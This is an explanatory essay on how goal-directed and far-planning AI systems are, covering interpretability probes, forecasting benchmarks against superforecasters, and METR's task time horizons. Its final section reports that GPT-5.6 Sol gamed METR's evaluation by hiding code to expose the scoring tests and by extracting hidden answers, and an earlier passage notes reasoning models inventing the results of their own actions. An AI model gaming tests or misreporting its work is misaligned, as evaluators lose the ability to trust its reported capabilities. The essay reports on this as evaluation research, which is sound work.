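Measuring optimisation in bits lets us compare very different systems. Natural selection has enormous optimisation power, since only a tiny share of the possible arrangements of matter can see or fly. But someone who wins a raffle with one of 1,024 tickets also gets 10 bits, through luck. It takes repeated results to tell luck from skill, and even those don't show that a system plans, because a thermostat also reaches its target repeatedly without planning.

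The essay *Consequentialists* defines a consequentialist as a set of reflexes that work together to take in resources, plus somewhere to store them. Unlike rival accounts, this one doesn't require the system to forecast anything. If someone puts a hundred-dollar bill on a rock, the rock does nothing with it and anyone can take it back, which suggests that the rock isn't an agent. The account helps identify which systems are likely to gain influence over the world. But it would include an animal that hoards food purely by instinct, and might exclude a careful planner who gives everything away.

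### How fully a system uses its abilities

A system may be able to predict and plan but not bother to do so. In *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025) define goal-directedness as the propensity to use available resources and capabilities to achieve a given goal. They calculate it as:

(actual result − random result) / (result with full use of abilities − random result)

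A model that makes full use of its abilities scores 1, even if they are poor, and one that does no better than chance scores 0.

The main difficulty is finding out what a model could have achieved. Everitt and colleagues used tasks that divide naturally into parts and tested each part separately. In one task, a model had to build the tallest possible tower from two blocks. The blocks were between 5 and 10 cm high, and the model could measure each one as often as it liked, but every measurement had a random error of about 10%. In a separate test, the model only had to estimate the height of one block, and the researchers recorded its errors.

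They then simulated the tower task 10,000 times. In each simulation, they added errors of the recorded size to the true heights and picked the two blocks that seemed tallest. The average height of these towers is what the model should achieve if it measures as carefully as it did in the separate test. Suppose this average is 17 cm, a random pair of blocks averages 15 cm, and the model's own towers average 16.5 cm. Its goal-directedness is then (16.5 − 15) / (17 − 15) = 0.75.

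In the other tasks, the models had to divide the blocks into two towers of similar height. Sometimes they only had to name the best arrangement, and sometimes they had to build it while the program replaced 20% of their actions with random ones and occasionally inserted text from Wikipedia as a distraction. In the hardest version, they also had to measure the blocks first. Everitt and colleagues tested eight models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic in March and April 2025, using at most five blocks at a time.

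Most of the models didn't use their abilities fully. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest, and their shortfall was too small to be certain about. The most common problem was too few measurements. Every model measured each block fewer times when measuring was part of a larger task than when it was the whole task. In one run, Gemini 1.5 Pro measured every block once, wrote that it should probably take more measurements, and continued without doing so.

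The larger tasks involved more text, but that doesn't explain most of the models' shortfall. When the researchers had the Gemini models complete the parts one by one in a single long conversation, the models generally did better than on the full task. Telling Gemini 2.0 Flash to "really go for it" improved its towers, and telling it that its answer didn't matter made them worse. Even with encouragement, it fell well short of what it could have done.

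The models ranked similarly for goal-directedness on all four tasks, which suggests that it is a fairly stable property of a model. Goal-directedness also differed from ability. GPT-4o was almost perfect at building towers to a given specification, but when it also had to plan them, it did no better than models that were worse at building. All the tasks involved blocks, and the models are now old. The researchers also left out reasoning models, which often made up the results of their own actions.

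A model that has goals may still score low because its developers trained it to give short answers or finish quickly, which conflicts with measuring a block ten times. A model could also score high without forecasting consequences, since a simple mechanism that always does as much as it can would score 1.

*A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (Arghal, Chen and colleagues, 2026) includes something closer to a change-of-consequence test. GPT-OSS-20B, a small OpenAI model, had to find its way through grids to a goal. In some grids, a locked door blocked the way, and the model collected the key it needed in every run. When the researchers removed the door, which made the key useless, the model collected it in only 17% of runs. The model had no chance to practise without the door, so most of the change seems to come from the model taking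 account of what the key was for.

But the key still influenced the model somewhat. When there was no door, 75% of the model's wrong moves were towards the key. When two paths were equally short and one contained a useless key, the model collected the key in 67% of runs. Arghal and colleagues suggest that the model had learned from its training text that keys help people progress in games. If so, its behaviour was a mixture of planning and something like habit.

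### Forecasts inside neural networks

Researchers have also looked for forecasts inside networks, since a large enough table of moves could produce the same behaviour as forecasting. One tool is a probe, a small separate program trained to read information from a network's activations, the numbers it computes while it works. If a probe can read a future move, the activations contain information about that move. To find out whether the network uses that information, researchers alter the activations and see whether its choice changes.

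An early study, *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (Jenner et al., 2024), tested the neural network of the chess program Leela Chess Zero without its usual search. The researchers used puzzles that a weaker network got wrong. In positions where the network predicted a single best sequence of moves, a probe identified the best move two turns ahead with 92% accuracy. The researchers also altered the activations for the square where that later move would end. This made the network much less likely to find the right first move, whereas altering the activations for most other squares had little effect. The network therefore relied on information about a future move to choose its current one.

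*Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush et al., 2025) describes more extensive plans in a network that had learned to play Sokoban, a puzzle game about pushing boxes onto targets. The player can't pull a box, so a careless push can make the puzzle unsolvable. The network had learned by trial and error, without a model of the game or a built-in search. For each square, probes could read the direction from which the network would step onto it and the direction in which it would push a box off it. Together these readings formed a route, which the network extended and corrected as it did more computation. It appeared to work forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets at the same time.

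When Bush and colleagues edited the activations to represent a different route, the network often followed that route. It also solved more puzzles when it had extra time before its first move. These results show that training by trial and error can produce a planner. But the plans in both studies consist entirely of moves in one game, so the results are evidence only of narrow consequentialist reasoning.

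Language models are more informative about general reasoning. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Anthropic researchers studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku writes rhyming couplets. They gave it a first line about a man who saw a carrot and had to "grab it". Activations representing "rabbit" and "habit" were present before the model began the second line, which ended in "rabbit". When the researchers suppressed "rabbit", the model wrote a line ending in "habit". When they inserted "green", it wrote a different line that led up to that word.

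The model had evidently chosen an ending and then found words that led to it, much like backward chaining. But its plan covered only one line of verse, and the outcome was a word the model would write itself, so planning the rhyme didn't require a forecast of how the world would respond to an action. The researchers said their methods gave them satisfying insight into only about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

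In the grid study, the outcome depended on an environment outside the model. Before GPT-OSS-20B began to reason, Arghal and colleagues' best probes identified what was in each square with about 70% accuracy and usually placed the model and the goal within two squares of their true positions. The researchers then worked out the best moves if the probes' map were correct. On average, 58% of the moves that were wrong on the real grid were right on this map, so many of the model's mistakes may have come from an inaccurate map rather than a failure to pursue the goal.

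Another probe was trained to predict the model's next ten moves. Using activations from after the model had finished reasoning, it predicted the next move correctly 66% of the time, compared with 25% for random guessing. It was much less accurate on longer sequences, getting the first five moves all right at most 7% of the time, using activations from before the model reasoned. That is far above the 0.1% expected from random guessing, but moves towards a goal often repeat, so a simple guess such as "right, right, right, right, right" would also beat chance.

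Arghal and colleagues couldn't confirm that the model used this information to choose its moves. They took activations from grids where the model or the goal was in a different place, and inserted them at the points in the text where the probes had read the map. Replacing activations at a single layer had no effect. The model's choices changed only when they did so at every layer at once, and only at the grid's description or immediately before the model answered.

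## How well humans and AI systems forecast

An agent that chooses actions by their predicted outcomes needs reasonably accurate predictions. Researchers test accuracy by asking people and AI systems how likely various events are, then waiting to see what happens. By 2026, the best AI systems were about as accurate as the best human forecasters in these tests. But most of the questions are about events in the next few months, and few are about what would happen if someone took a particular action, which a consequentialist reasoner has to know.

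### Scoring a forecast

The usual measure of accuracy is the Brier score. For a yes-or-no question, it is:

Brier score = (p − o)²

Here p is the probability the forecaster gave, and o is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. A forecast of 0.9 scores 0.01 if the event happens and 0.81 if it doesn't, so lower scores are better. A forecaster's overall score is the average across their questions. Someone who always answers 0.5 gets 0.25, and someone who is always certain and always right gets 0.

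Forecasters do best on this measure by giving their real opinion. If an event has a true chance of q, a forecast of p will on average score:

q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = (p − q)² + q(1 − q)

This is lowest when p equals q. For example, if q is 0.7, a forecast of 0.7 scores 0.21 on average and a forecast of 0.9 scores 0.25. On the right-hand side, (p − q)² is the forecaster's own error, and q(1 − q) comes from chance, which even a perfect forecaster can't avoid.

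A forecaster is well calibrated if the events they call 70% likely happen about 70% of the time, and likewise for other probabilities. Calibration alone doesn't make forecasts useful. Suppose it rains on half of all days. Someone who says 50% every morning is perfectly calibrated and has a Brier score (the mean squared error of the forecasts, where lower is better) of 0.25. Someone who says 90% on half the mornings and 10% on the rest, with rain following at those rates, is also perfectly calibrated but scores 0.09. Only the second person's forecasts help people decide which days to carry an umbrella.

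Two forecasters' scores are comparable only if their questions were equally hard, since anyone can get close to 0 by predicting that the sun will rise. The best solution is to give everyone the same questions, but developers release new AI models every few months, and hiring experts to compete with each one is expensive. ForecastBench, which the Forecasting Research Institute runs, instead estimates how hard each question was and adjusts for it. For questions from prediction markets, where people bet on events and the price serves as a probability, the benchmark subtracts the market's Brier score from the forecaster's (Dominus, 2026, *The Copier Line*).

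Suppose the market gives an event a probability of 0.6, a forecaster gives it 0.7, and it happens. The market scores 0.16 and the forecaster 0.09, so the adjusted score is −0.07. On an easier question, the market gives the event 0.95, the forecaster gives it 0.9, and it again happens. The forecaster's raw score improves to 0.01, but the adjusted score worsens to +0.0075 because the market scored 0.0025.

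### Superforecasters

The human benchmark in much of this research comes from a series of tournaments that US intelligence agencies sponsored in the 2010s. The psychologists Barbara Mellers and Philip Tetlock helped lead the winning entry, the Good Judgment Project. Each year the project put its most accurate forecasters together in teams. Mellers and colleagues reported in 2015 that these "superforecasters" stayed highly accurate. If they had merely been lucky, their results should have fallen back towards the average the following year.

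Mellers and colleagues found that superforecasters could tell apart events that would and wouldn't happen 300 days ahead as reliably as regular forecasters could 60 days ahead, according to Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*. The researchers attributed this to a combination of ability and thinking style, forecasting skills, motivation, and a better working environment, which included the teams. The project therefore created part of the advantage, and a superforecaster working alone may not show all of it.

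Good forecasters usually start from a base rate, which is how often similar events have happened before, and then adjust it slightly for the details of the case. For example, to predict whether a president will win re-election, they might start from the share of past presidents who did, and then look at the polls.

### ForecastBench

ForecastBench tests AI systems on 500 yes-or-no questions every two weeks. A program generates half of them from public datasets (for example, whether a measure of expected inflation will be higher in a year). The other half come from prediction markets and forecasting websites (for example, whether a human will set foot on Mars by 2030).

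In October 2025, Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger reported in *How well can large language models predict the future?* that superforecasters were still more accurate than language models, with an adjusted Brier score of 0.081 against 0.101 for the best model, GPT-4.5. Always answering 0.5 would have produced a higher error, which superforecasters reduced by 68% and GPT-4.5 by 60%. Models had also overtaken the general public, whose median forecast fell from second place to 22nd in a year. The statistician Nate Silver had recently predicted that AI would take 10 to 15 years to match top human forecasters, while the economist Tyler Cowen had predicted one or two. Bastani and colleagues extended the trend and projected that models would match superforecasters in November 2026, with a 95% confidence interval from December 2025 to January 2028.

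The Forecasting Research Institute published *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* in July 2026. The top system, from Cassi AI, breaks a question into smaller ones, searches for recent information, collects forecasts from several language models, and uses another model to weigh their reasoning. The institute tested whether the superforecasters were more accurate than each leading system. The p-value was 0.41 for Cassi, 0.16 and 0.15 for two entries from xAI, and 0.14 for one from Google DeepMind. A p-value is the probability of seeing a gap at least as large as the one observed if there were no real difference, and researchers usually require one below 0.05 before they claim a difference.

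These p-values don't justify declaring the superforecasters better, but they don't prove that the AI systems are equally good, because a small test can easily miss a real gap. The institute noted that the confidence intervals overlap substantially, that the results may shift as more questions resolve, and that the evidence supports parity better than an AI lead.

Cassi's system also became the first named entry to rank above the superforecasters on market questions. AI systems had matched the superforecasters on dataset questions in May, but those questions suit a machine that can look up a lot of data and calculate base rates. Market questions more often concern one-off events that call for judgment.

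### The dispute over parity

Good Judgment, a company that grew out of the original project and sells superforecasters' services, published a rebuttal a week later. It has a commercial interest in the outcome, but some of its objections are strong.

Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* first objects that the human scores are out of date. Thirty-nine superforecasters answered one set of questions in July 2024, and the AI systems have been answering different ones since. The comparison therefore depends on the difficulty adjustment, which the institute admits becomes less reliable over time. Dominus, a pseudonymous writer, checked whether the superforecasters had benefited from their particular mix of market questions. Correcting for how uncertain the market had been about each question changed their adjusted score only from −0.0173 to −0.0179. This is reassuring about the method, although only 57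 of the superforecasters' market questions had resolved. The check also can't show how well superforecasters would do now, with two more years of experience and AI tools for research. The institute announced a new superforecaster round for autumn 2026, but its results don't seem to be out yet.

The company's second objection is that the test left out teamwork. According to Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)*, the superforecasters had many questions, little time and no teams. About eight people answered each question, whereas even a basic commercial project uses at least 16, who can also revise their forecasts as news comes in. A partial answer is that ForecastBench uses the superforecasters' median, which is usually more accurate than a typical member of the group. A commenter on the Forecasting Research Institute's 2025 results thought it unfair to compare this median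 with a single language model, though that complaint is weaker now that the leading AI systems also combine several forecasts. But taking the median of separate forecasts doesn't replace discussion, so the results don't show whether AI would match a well-run team.

The third objection is that AI systems may be copying market prices. ForecastBench shows forecasters the market price from ten days before the deadline, and Bastani and colleagues had found that GPT-4.5 mostly repeated it. The correlation between its forecasts and the prices was 0.994. Good Judgment argues that the newer systems may be doing something similar.

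The superforecasters saw the prices as well. One of them wrote, "I think the current market price of 36% is about right." Dominus therefore asked how much each forecaster had added to the price. The comparison uses the benchmark's current 0–100 scale, on which higher is better and always answering 0.5 scores 50:

| Forecaster | Score on market questions |
|---|---|
| ForecastBench's own models, without the price | 51.5 |
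| ForecastBench's own models, with the price | 68.1 |
| Anyone who copies the price shown | 70.9 |
| Anyone who copies the price at the deadline | 72.3 |
| Superforecasters | 75.6 |
| Cassi's system | 76.6 |

Ordinary models got nearly all of their apparent skill from the market price they were shown, and would have scored better by copying it exactly. Copying can't fully explain the scores of Cassi's system or the superforecasters. But Dominus tested 527 entries, and with that many, a few will look good by luck. After a correction for this, none had clearly beaten the price and 442 had clearly done worse. Cassi's system and the superforecasters seem to beat it only without the correction, with p-values of 0.004 and 0.017. There is therefore little evidence that any human or AI system in the test adds much to a good prediction market.

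Good Judgment also cites a *Financial Times* test on US interest-rate decisions, in which an AI system relied heavily on market prices and did about as well as the market. The company says superforecasters have consistently done better. Before the September 2025 decision, they put the chance of a cut at 100%, while the market put it in the low 90s. They were right, but a 92% forecast would have scored 0.0064, compared with their 0, so it would take many decisions to distinguish skill from overconfidence.

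### Professionals against bots on Metaculus

Metaculus, a forecasting website, avoids the problem of an old human baseline by giving people and AI bots the same new questions. In its spring 2026 tournament, 173 bots forecast on 297 questions, and ten professional forecasters answered 99 of them. The bots couldn't see the professionals' forecasts. Metaculus used the questions the professionals didn't answer to choose the ten best bots, then compared those bots' combined forecast with the professionals' combined forecast.

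The head-to-head score uses logarithms instead of squares. On a yes-or-no question, it is 100 × ln(b/h), where b is the probability the bots gave to what actually happened and h is the probability the humans gave. If the Pros gave it 80%, the bots score about −20 for giving it 65.5% and about −1.25 for giving it 79%. The average scores so far are:

| Season | Bot team's score against the Pros | Statistically clear win for the Pros? |
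|---|---|---|
| July–September 2024 | −11.3 | Yes |
| October–December 2024 | −8.9 | No |
| January–March 2025 | −17.7 | Yes |
| April–June 2025 | −20.03 | Yes |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | No |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | No |

The bots were further behind the Pros in mid-2025 than at the start, but almost caught up within a year. Good Judgment wrote in July 2026, before Metaculus had published its spring analysis, that the Pros had led every contest "by a large margin".

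*FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports a p-value of 0.935 for the latest gap between the Pros and the bots. Together with the score, this implies a margin of error of about 6 points. The real difference could therefore be as large as the Pros assigning a probability of 80% to what happens and the bots 75%, or the reverse.

The humans look better when forecasters are ranked individually. In the spring, nine of the ten Pros beat every bot, and in the summer four did. But there were far more bots than Pros, and comparing more individuals makes it more likely that luck will put someone in the wrong place. Combining forecasts also helped the bots. In the spring, the best single bot scored −4.51 against the Pro team, while teams of two to ten bots scored around −2. Adding weaker bots made the scores worse, and a team of all 274 bots in the summer scored −12.08.

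The spring results also differed by type of question. The bot team did worse than the Pros on yes-or-no and multiple-choice questions and better on numerical ones, such as how many cars Tesla would deliver in a quarter. Only 21 numerical questions were scored, so this may not last. Good Judgment complains that ForecastBench has only yes-or-no questions, and this result suggests that adding other types wouldn't necessarily favour humans.

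### The Metaculus Cup

The Metaculus Cup is a separate contest, open to the public, in which humans and bots compete as individuals on about 50 questions. The questions included the price of oil and whether an outbreak of hantavirus would spread beyond a cruise ship. On 5 September 2026, an AI won the contest for the first time, and AI systems also came second and fifth. The winner's developer, Jeffrey Liang, said he had spent less than 150 hours and a couple of thousand dollars on the system. He beat four startups that had raised more than $15 million between them.

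The Cup is weaker evidence than the contest with the Pros. Its human entrants aren't necessarily the best in the world, and many answer only a few questions, which limits their scores because points add up over time. For example, *AI forecasting in 2026* reports that one of Metaculus's own bots came 33rd out of 1,130 people in the spring Cup, but also 33rd among the 54 who had answered more than three-quarters of the questions.

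Luck also has a large effect on results. A bot from the startup Preseen came third in the spring but was about 40th partway through the summer. In Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines*, a forecaster who works with Preseen describes such performances as closer to exhibition results than to strict head-to-head tests. A year earlier, he believed language models couldn't compete with the best humans, but he now thinks they are close.

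### How all of these results can be true

If the best humans and the best AI systems are about equally accurate, one would expect roughly these seemingly conflicting results: ForecastBench finds no clear difference, the Pros beat the bots by a tiny margin, four Pros beat every individual bot, and a bot wins the Cup. If ten people and ten bots of identical skill entered a contest, a bot would win half the time. The winner would tend to be lucky as well as skilled, for the same reason that the best-looking of many plans tends to be overrated.

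The tests also compare different things. ForecastBench compares a modern AI system with a group's old median forecast, the Pro tournament compares two selected teams, and the Cup ranks anyone who enters. An AI system could outperform most Cup entrants and still do slightly worse than a team of professionals.

Some AI developers have made large profits on prediction markets, but these profits don't necessarily contradict Dominus's finding. One of Preseen's developers turned $35 into $1.94 million in seven months on the prediction market Kalshi. A trader can ignore every market where the price looks right and bet only on the exceptions, whereas ForecastBench scores a system on every question. AI can also search through hundreds of small markets that no skilled human has time to check, according to an Astral Codex Ten post about AI forecasters. The developer himself thought he couldn't repeat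 the feat, because he had already taken the easy money. His return was also the sixth-best in Kalshi's history, so it isn't good evidence of how the typical AI trader performs.

Speed may be the larger advantage for an agent that has to compare many possible actions. The blogger asked an AI system from FutureSearch whether the rate of colds in the United States would halve by 2040, and it read over 200 sources and replied in five minutes, for $8. A forecast from human superforecasters can take a week and cost more than $10,000, which few people would pay for each of 20 options.

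### What choosing requires

Even a perfect result on these tests would leave some doubt about an agent's ability to choose, because a choice depends on the differences between options. The blog's author also asked two AI systems how likely the United States and China were to sign a treaty to slow down AI, with a technical system for checking compliance. They answered 1% and 2.2%. To decide whether to work on the treaty, a campaigner would need to know how much the campaign would change the probability, which these forecasts don't include.

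A forecasting mistake can be too small for any existing test to detect and still reverse a decision. Suppose the campaign would raise the chance from 1% to 2%. If the treaty is valuable enough, this could justify a great deal of work. A forecaster who says 1% in both cases would conclude that the campaign is useless. By the formula above, this mistake would add only (0.01)² = 0.0001 to their average Brier score, which is 1/200 of the gap between GPT-4.5 and the superforecasters in 2025.

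Researchers can instead ask conditional questions, such as how likely a stock market crash is if a certain party wins. When the Forecasting Research Institute tested AI systems on these around 2025, the systems did significantly worse than on ordinary questions and seemed not to fully understand the conditional ones. The institute's staff told Astral Codex Ten in 2026 that they expected gradual improvement. They thought AI was still worse than top superforecasters at conditional questions, but wouldn't guess whether it was better or worse than an average smart person. They are preparing a benchmark to find out.

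Conditional questions are also slow to score, because one can score them only if the condition comes true. If 1,000 questions each have a condition with a 10% chance of coming true, about 900 can't be scored. The other 100 would still test only conditional forecasts, but the donor in the earlier election example needed an interventional one.

The institute's solution is to use Freeciv, the strategy game from CivWorldBench, where researchers can replay saved games to score causal forecasts directly. They can also ask plain and conditional questions about the same games and measure how much accuracy an AI system loses from one kind of question to the next. They hope this loss is similar in the real world, even though real events are harder to predict than games. It may differ, because an economy has no complete rulebook that a system could read, as it can with Freeciv.

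The models estimated the size of effects poorly in CivWorldBench, which gives some reason for concern. But CivWorldBench includes no human scores on its questions, so we don't know whether people would do better.

### Long-range questions

Many important choices have effects over decades, but forecasts of those effects also take decades to check. ForecastBench includes questions about periods of up to ten years, though most of those that have resolved covered short periods, and the Cup lasts four months. Yann Riviere, a forecaster at the AI company Mantic, thinks humans still forecast better than AI systems over periods of years, but capable AI forecasters haven't existed for long enough to test this properly.

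For now, one can only check whether forecasters agree. On the question about colds, FutureSearch's system gave a probability of 7%, Preseen's gave 8.8%, and a human superforecaster gave 5–10%. Their agreement is a little reassuring, but the forecasters may have relied on the same evidence and made the same mistakes. The AI systems' closest competitor on such a question is a person using the same base rates.

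A more promising idea is to train an AI system only on information from before a certain date and ask it to forecast what came next. Startups already do something similar over shorter periods. They give their systems snapshots of old data, compare the forecasts with what happened, and adjust the systems' instructions. AI systems could practise long-range forecasting in a way that people can't, because people can't forget the last ten years. But it is difficult to make sure that the system has had no access to later information.

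### Forecasting AI itself

Top forecasters, both human and AI, have repeatedly underestimated how fast AI would improve. In the summer of 2026, they gave AI only a 5% chance of solving one of the Millennium Problems (famous unsolved problems in mathematics) that year. Astral Codex Ten lists this forecast among their failures. Forecasters on Metaculus gave a 15% chance that a bot would win the summer Cup, and one did.

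A single surprise isn't much evidence of a mistake, because events with a 5% chance should happen one time in 20. Several surprises aren't much evidence either if they share a cause. Suppose someone forecasts a 5% chance that AI will gain each of ten abilities. If AI progress as a whole is faster than expected, AI may gain many of them. Some experts therefore treat the whole record since 2022 as one large error, and expect forecasts to be more accurate in future.

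Others blame the standard method of starting from base rates, which works when the future resembles the past but may fail in a field where the trend is unusually steep. Forecasters who reasoned from a general theory, such as the idea that larger models trained on more data keep getting better, have done better on AI than they usually do in other fields. An agent can trust AI forecasts about AI as much as any others if the errors were bad luck. But if the method is wrong, its forecasts will keep failing on questions where the world is changing fastest, and planning around new technology depends on those questions.

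Changing the prompt doesn't solve the problem. According to the institute's staff, an AI system told to assume rapid progress raises its estimates on every question about AI without working out what rapid progress would imply for each.

### The limit set by chance

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, quoted in Astral Codex Ten, predict that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting geopolitical events such as elections, particularly if the people work in teams and have simple automated tools. They think forecasting has a high "irreducible error", because events depend so much on chance, and that humans are already close to the limit. They contrast forecasting with games like chess, where human limitations are severe and AI can far exceed people.

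They claim that, for good human forecasters, the q(1 − q) term in the average Brier score is large and the (p − q)² term is already small. If an event has a 70% chance (q) and a superforecaster says 75% (p), the superforecaster's average score is 0.2125. A perfect forecaster would average 0.21, so the superforecaster has almost no room to improve.

But q depends on what the forecaster knows. Suppose a forecaster with better information can divide these 70% events into two equal groups, one where the chance is 95% and one where it is 45%. The average unavoidable error then falls from 0.21 to about 0.15, because some of the error that seemed due to chance was due to missing information. The question is how much such information AI could use that skilled humans can't.

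There is some evidence that forecasts may never be much more accurate than those of simple statistical models. In a 2010 study, Daniel Reeves and colleagues found that prediction markets, where people have money at stake, were only 3% to 6% more accurate than such models at forecasting sports results and films' box office takings. Weather forecasts have a firmer limit, because chaos in the atmosphere makes them useless more than about 15 days ahead.

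Astral Codex Ten's *Does Forecasting Have Room At The Top?* replies that sports are a poor test, because leagues use salary caps and drafts to keep teams evenly matched, which makes games hard to predict. The 2010 study's percentages also obscure how much better the market did than the statistical model. The market improved on the model by half as much as the model had improved by considering the teams' records as well as who was playing at home. The post gives about a 70% chance that AI will go far beyond the best humans. That estimate is a guess, but the post's objections show that the study can't establish a general limit.

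Current results fit both views, because each predicts that AI would eventually match the best humans. A bot's victory in the Cup doesn't refute Narayanan and Kapoor, whose prediction is about trained people, especially in teams. To refute it, AI systems would have to beat such teams clearly and repeatedly on new geopolitical questions, with the humans free to discuss and to use simple tools. According to Astral Codex Ten, the answer should become fairly clear within a year and decisive within two. In February 2026, Metaculus (2026) projected slower progress, with standard AI models passing its Pros only in mid-2027.

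Even if Narayanan and Kapoor are right about elections, AI might still choose better than humans, because an agent can often pick actions whose results are easy to predict. For example, an agent that wants a coin to show heads can place it heads up on the table instead of tossing it and getting a result nobody can forecast.

If AI accuracy levels off near that of the best humans, this will be some evidence that much better forecasts aren't possible. But systems that rely on market prices and published human forecasts would tend to stop improving at about the human level even if much better forecasts were possible. To rule out this explanation, researchers would have to test systems that have no access to what human forecasters think.

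## How well humans and AI systems plan and carry out long tasks

An accurate forecast is of little use to an agent that can't find a good sequence of actions and carry it out. Tests of this ability are hard to interpret because an agent can fail a long task for many reasons. It may look too few steps ahead, lack a piece of knowledge, fail to notice a mistake, or lose track of what it was doing.

### How far ahead people plan

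Psychologists try to infer from people's choices how far ahead they think, because people's own accounts may be wrong. *Expertise increases planning depth in human gameplay* (van Opheusden, Kuperwajs and colleagues, 2023) did this with a version of four-in-a-row on a 4-by-9 board. The game has about 12 quadrillion unfinished positions, enough for planning to help, but it is much easier to model than chess.

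The researchers wrote a program that scores a position by counting features, such as nearly complete lines and pieces near the centre. It then searches forwards, exploring the most promising continuation first and dropping branches that score poorly. It ignores some features at random, as a distracted person would. The researchers adjusted the program's settings for each participant until its moves matched that person's as closely as possible. Planning depth is the length of the best line of play the fitted program finds. This counts both players' moves, so a depth of six means three moves by each side.

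The program predicted 41% of people's moves in games it hadn't been fitted to, far more than chance. It also predicted, less accurately, how long people would think and which squares they would look at. Observers who watched short stretches of play could tell the program from humans only 55% of the time.

Thirty people played five sessions against computer opponents. They improved by about 90 Elo points, so they would be expected to score about 63% against their earlier selves. Their planning depth rose by about a quarter of a move per session. Van Opheusden and colleagues attribute 36 of the 90 points to deeper planning and 46 to fewer oversights, while the players' judgment of positions didn't improve. Among 1,000 users of a mobile app, both planning depth and judgment improved with practice, though their judgment had started out worse than the first group's.

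Planning further ahead doesn't always help. Players given 20 seconds per move instead of 5 planned more deeply but played no better, apparently because they also overlooked more.

The program fitted people best with a planning depth of four to six moves, which is more than participants reported and more than earlier studies found. Van Opheusden and colleagues warn that people probably plan only the first few moves concretely and the later ones loosely. The program also tends to keep searching after its choice of move is settled, whereas people stop, and a version that stops earlier gives lower estimates. The increase in depth with practice is more certain than the depth estimate, because it appeared under a range of assumptions about stopping.

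The study bears on an old dispute, described in the commentary *Searching for answers* (2023), over whether expertise comes mostly from recognising patterns or from looking ahead. Recognising patterns may help players look ahead. The stronger players were better at remembering the features that matter in the game, and van Opheusden and colleagues suggest that seeing these features faster leaves more time to search.

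People also adjust how far they plan. *Adaptive planning depth in human problem-solving* found that when puzzles required looking one to eight steps ahead, people's first plans were usually about as deep as the puzzle needed. But *People use fast and flat simulation to reason about new games* suggests that people rely on quick, shallow simulation when a game is new to them. The depth measured in one game is therefore not a limit on how far a person can plan.

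### Board games and planning puzzles

Computers overtook people at chess in the 1990s, partly because they can search many more positions. The program fitted to experienced four-in-a-row players expands its search tree about 636 times per move, while AlphaZero searches 80,000 positions a second. One expansion covers several positions, so the two figures aren't directly comparable, but the gap is very large. These games test almost nothing but search, because the program has the rules, the goal and an exact model of what each move does, and it can't fail to carry out a move it has chosen.

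Language models were much worse at this kind of problem at first. In *PlanBench* (2023), Valmeekam, Marquez and colleagues asked models to rearrange stacks of blocks by moving one block at a time. GPT-4 produced a correct plan for about a third of the problems. When the researchers replaced the words for blocks and actions with misleading ones but kept the rules, GPT-4 solved only about 4%. The new words wouldn't have affected a planner that worked from the rules, so GPT-4 was probably relying on its familiarity with blocks.

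These results are now out of date. In 2024, OpenAI's o1-preview, an early model trained to reason at length before it answers, solved 98% of the ordinary problems and 53% of the disguised ones. A year later, Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp reported in *The 2025 Planning Performance of Frontier Large Language Models* that GPT-5 solved about as many standard planning problems as LAMA, a respected specialised planning program. All the language models still did worse on disguised problems, but the drop was smaller than for earlier models.

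Even with a correct plan, an agent carrying out a long task must deal with errors, missing information and conditions that differ from the plan's assumptions.

### Measuring tasks by how long people need

METR, a nonprofit organisation that evaluates AI systems, measures the difficulty of a task by how long it takes a skilled person. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the method. METR hires professionals, with about five years' experience on average, to attempt tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. It takes the geometric mean of the times of those who succeed. It then has an AI agent attempt each task six times and fits a curve that gives the chance of success for a task of length t:

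P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here β describes how steeply the chance of success falls as tasks get longer, and h, which METR calls the 50% time horizon, is the task length at which that chance is 50%. METR expects an agent with a two-hour horizon to succeed half the time at tasks that take a person two hours. The agent itself usually finishes several times faster.

METR (2026) published revised horizons in January as part of Time Horizon 1.1, which has 228 tasks. The table adds its later figure for Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model:

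| Model | Released | 50% time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes | 1.6–6.9 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 1.0 hour | 0.5–1.8 hours |
| o3 | April 2025 | 2.0 hours | 1.2–3.4 hours |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3.6 hours | 2.0–8.0 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 5.3 hours | 2.8–12.2 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 2026 | At least 16 hours | 8.5–55 hours |

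In March, METR corrected a statistical mistake that affected the earlier values, but the trend is too steep for the correction to matter much. In the January data, the horizon doubled every 131 days from 2023 onwards and every 89 days from 2024 onwards.

The latest values are much less certain than the early ones. METR says its tasks can't reliably measure horizons above 16 hours, because the best models now succeed at most of them. The human times for the longest tasks are also uncertain, because most are estimates. METR thinks 31 of its tasks would take a person eight hours or more, but people have been timed on only five of those.

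The horizon also applies to a particular kind of work, namely self-contained tasks with clear instructions and results that a program can score. The people METR timed knew as little about the task beforehand as the AI did, so METR compares them to new hires or freelancers, who would need longer than someone familiar with the project. *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (METR, 2025) looked at other tasks, including self-driving and the use of ordinary computer programs. Horizons grew exponentially there too, but from very different levels, and METR expects them to vary by several orders of magnitude across all economically valuable work.

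### Three readings for one model

In June 2026, METR (2026) tried to measure OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and got three very different results. The model had cheated more often than any other public model METR had tested with the same setup. In one task, it hid code in its early submissions that revealed the tests METR would use to score it. In another, it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer.

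| How METR counts cheating | 50% time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failure (the standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5–40 hours |
| As success | More than 270 hours | Not given |
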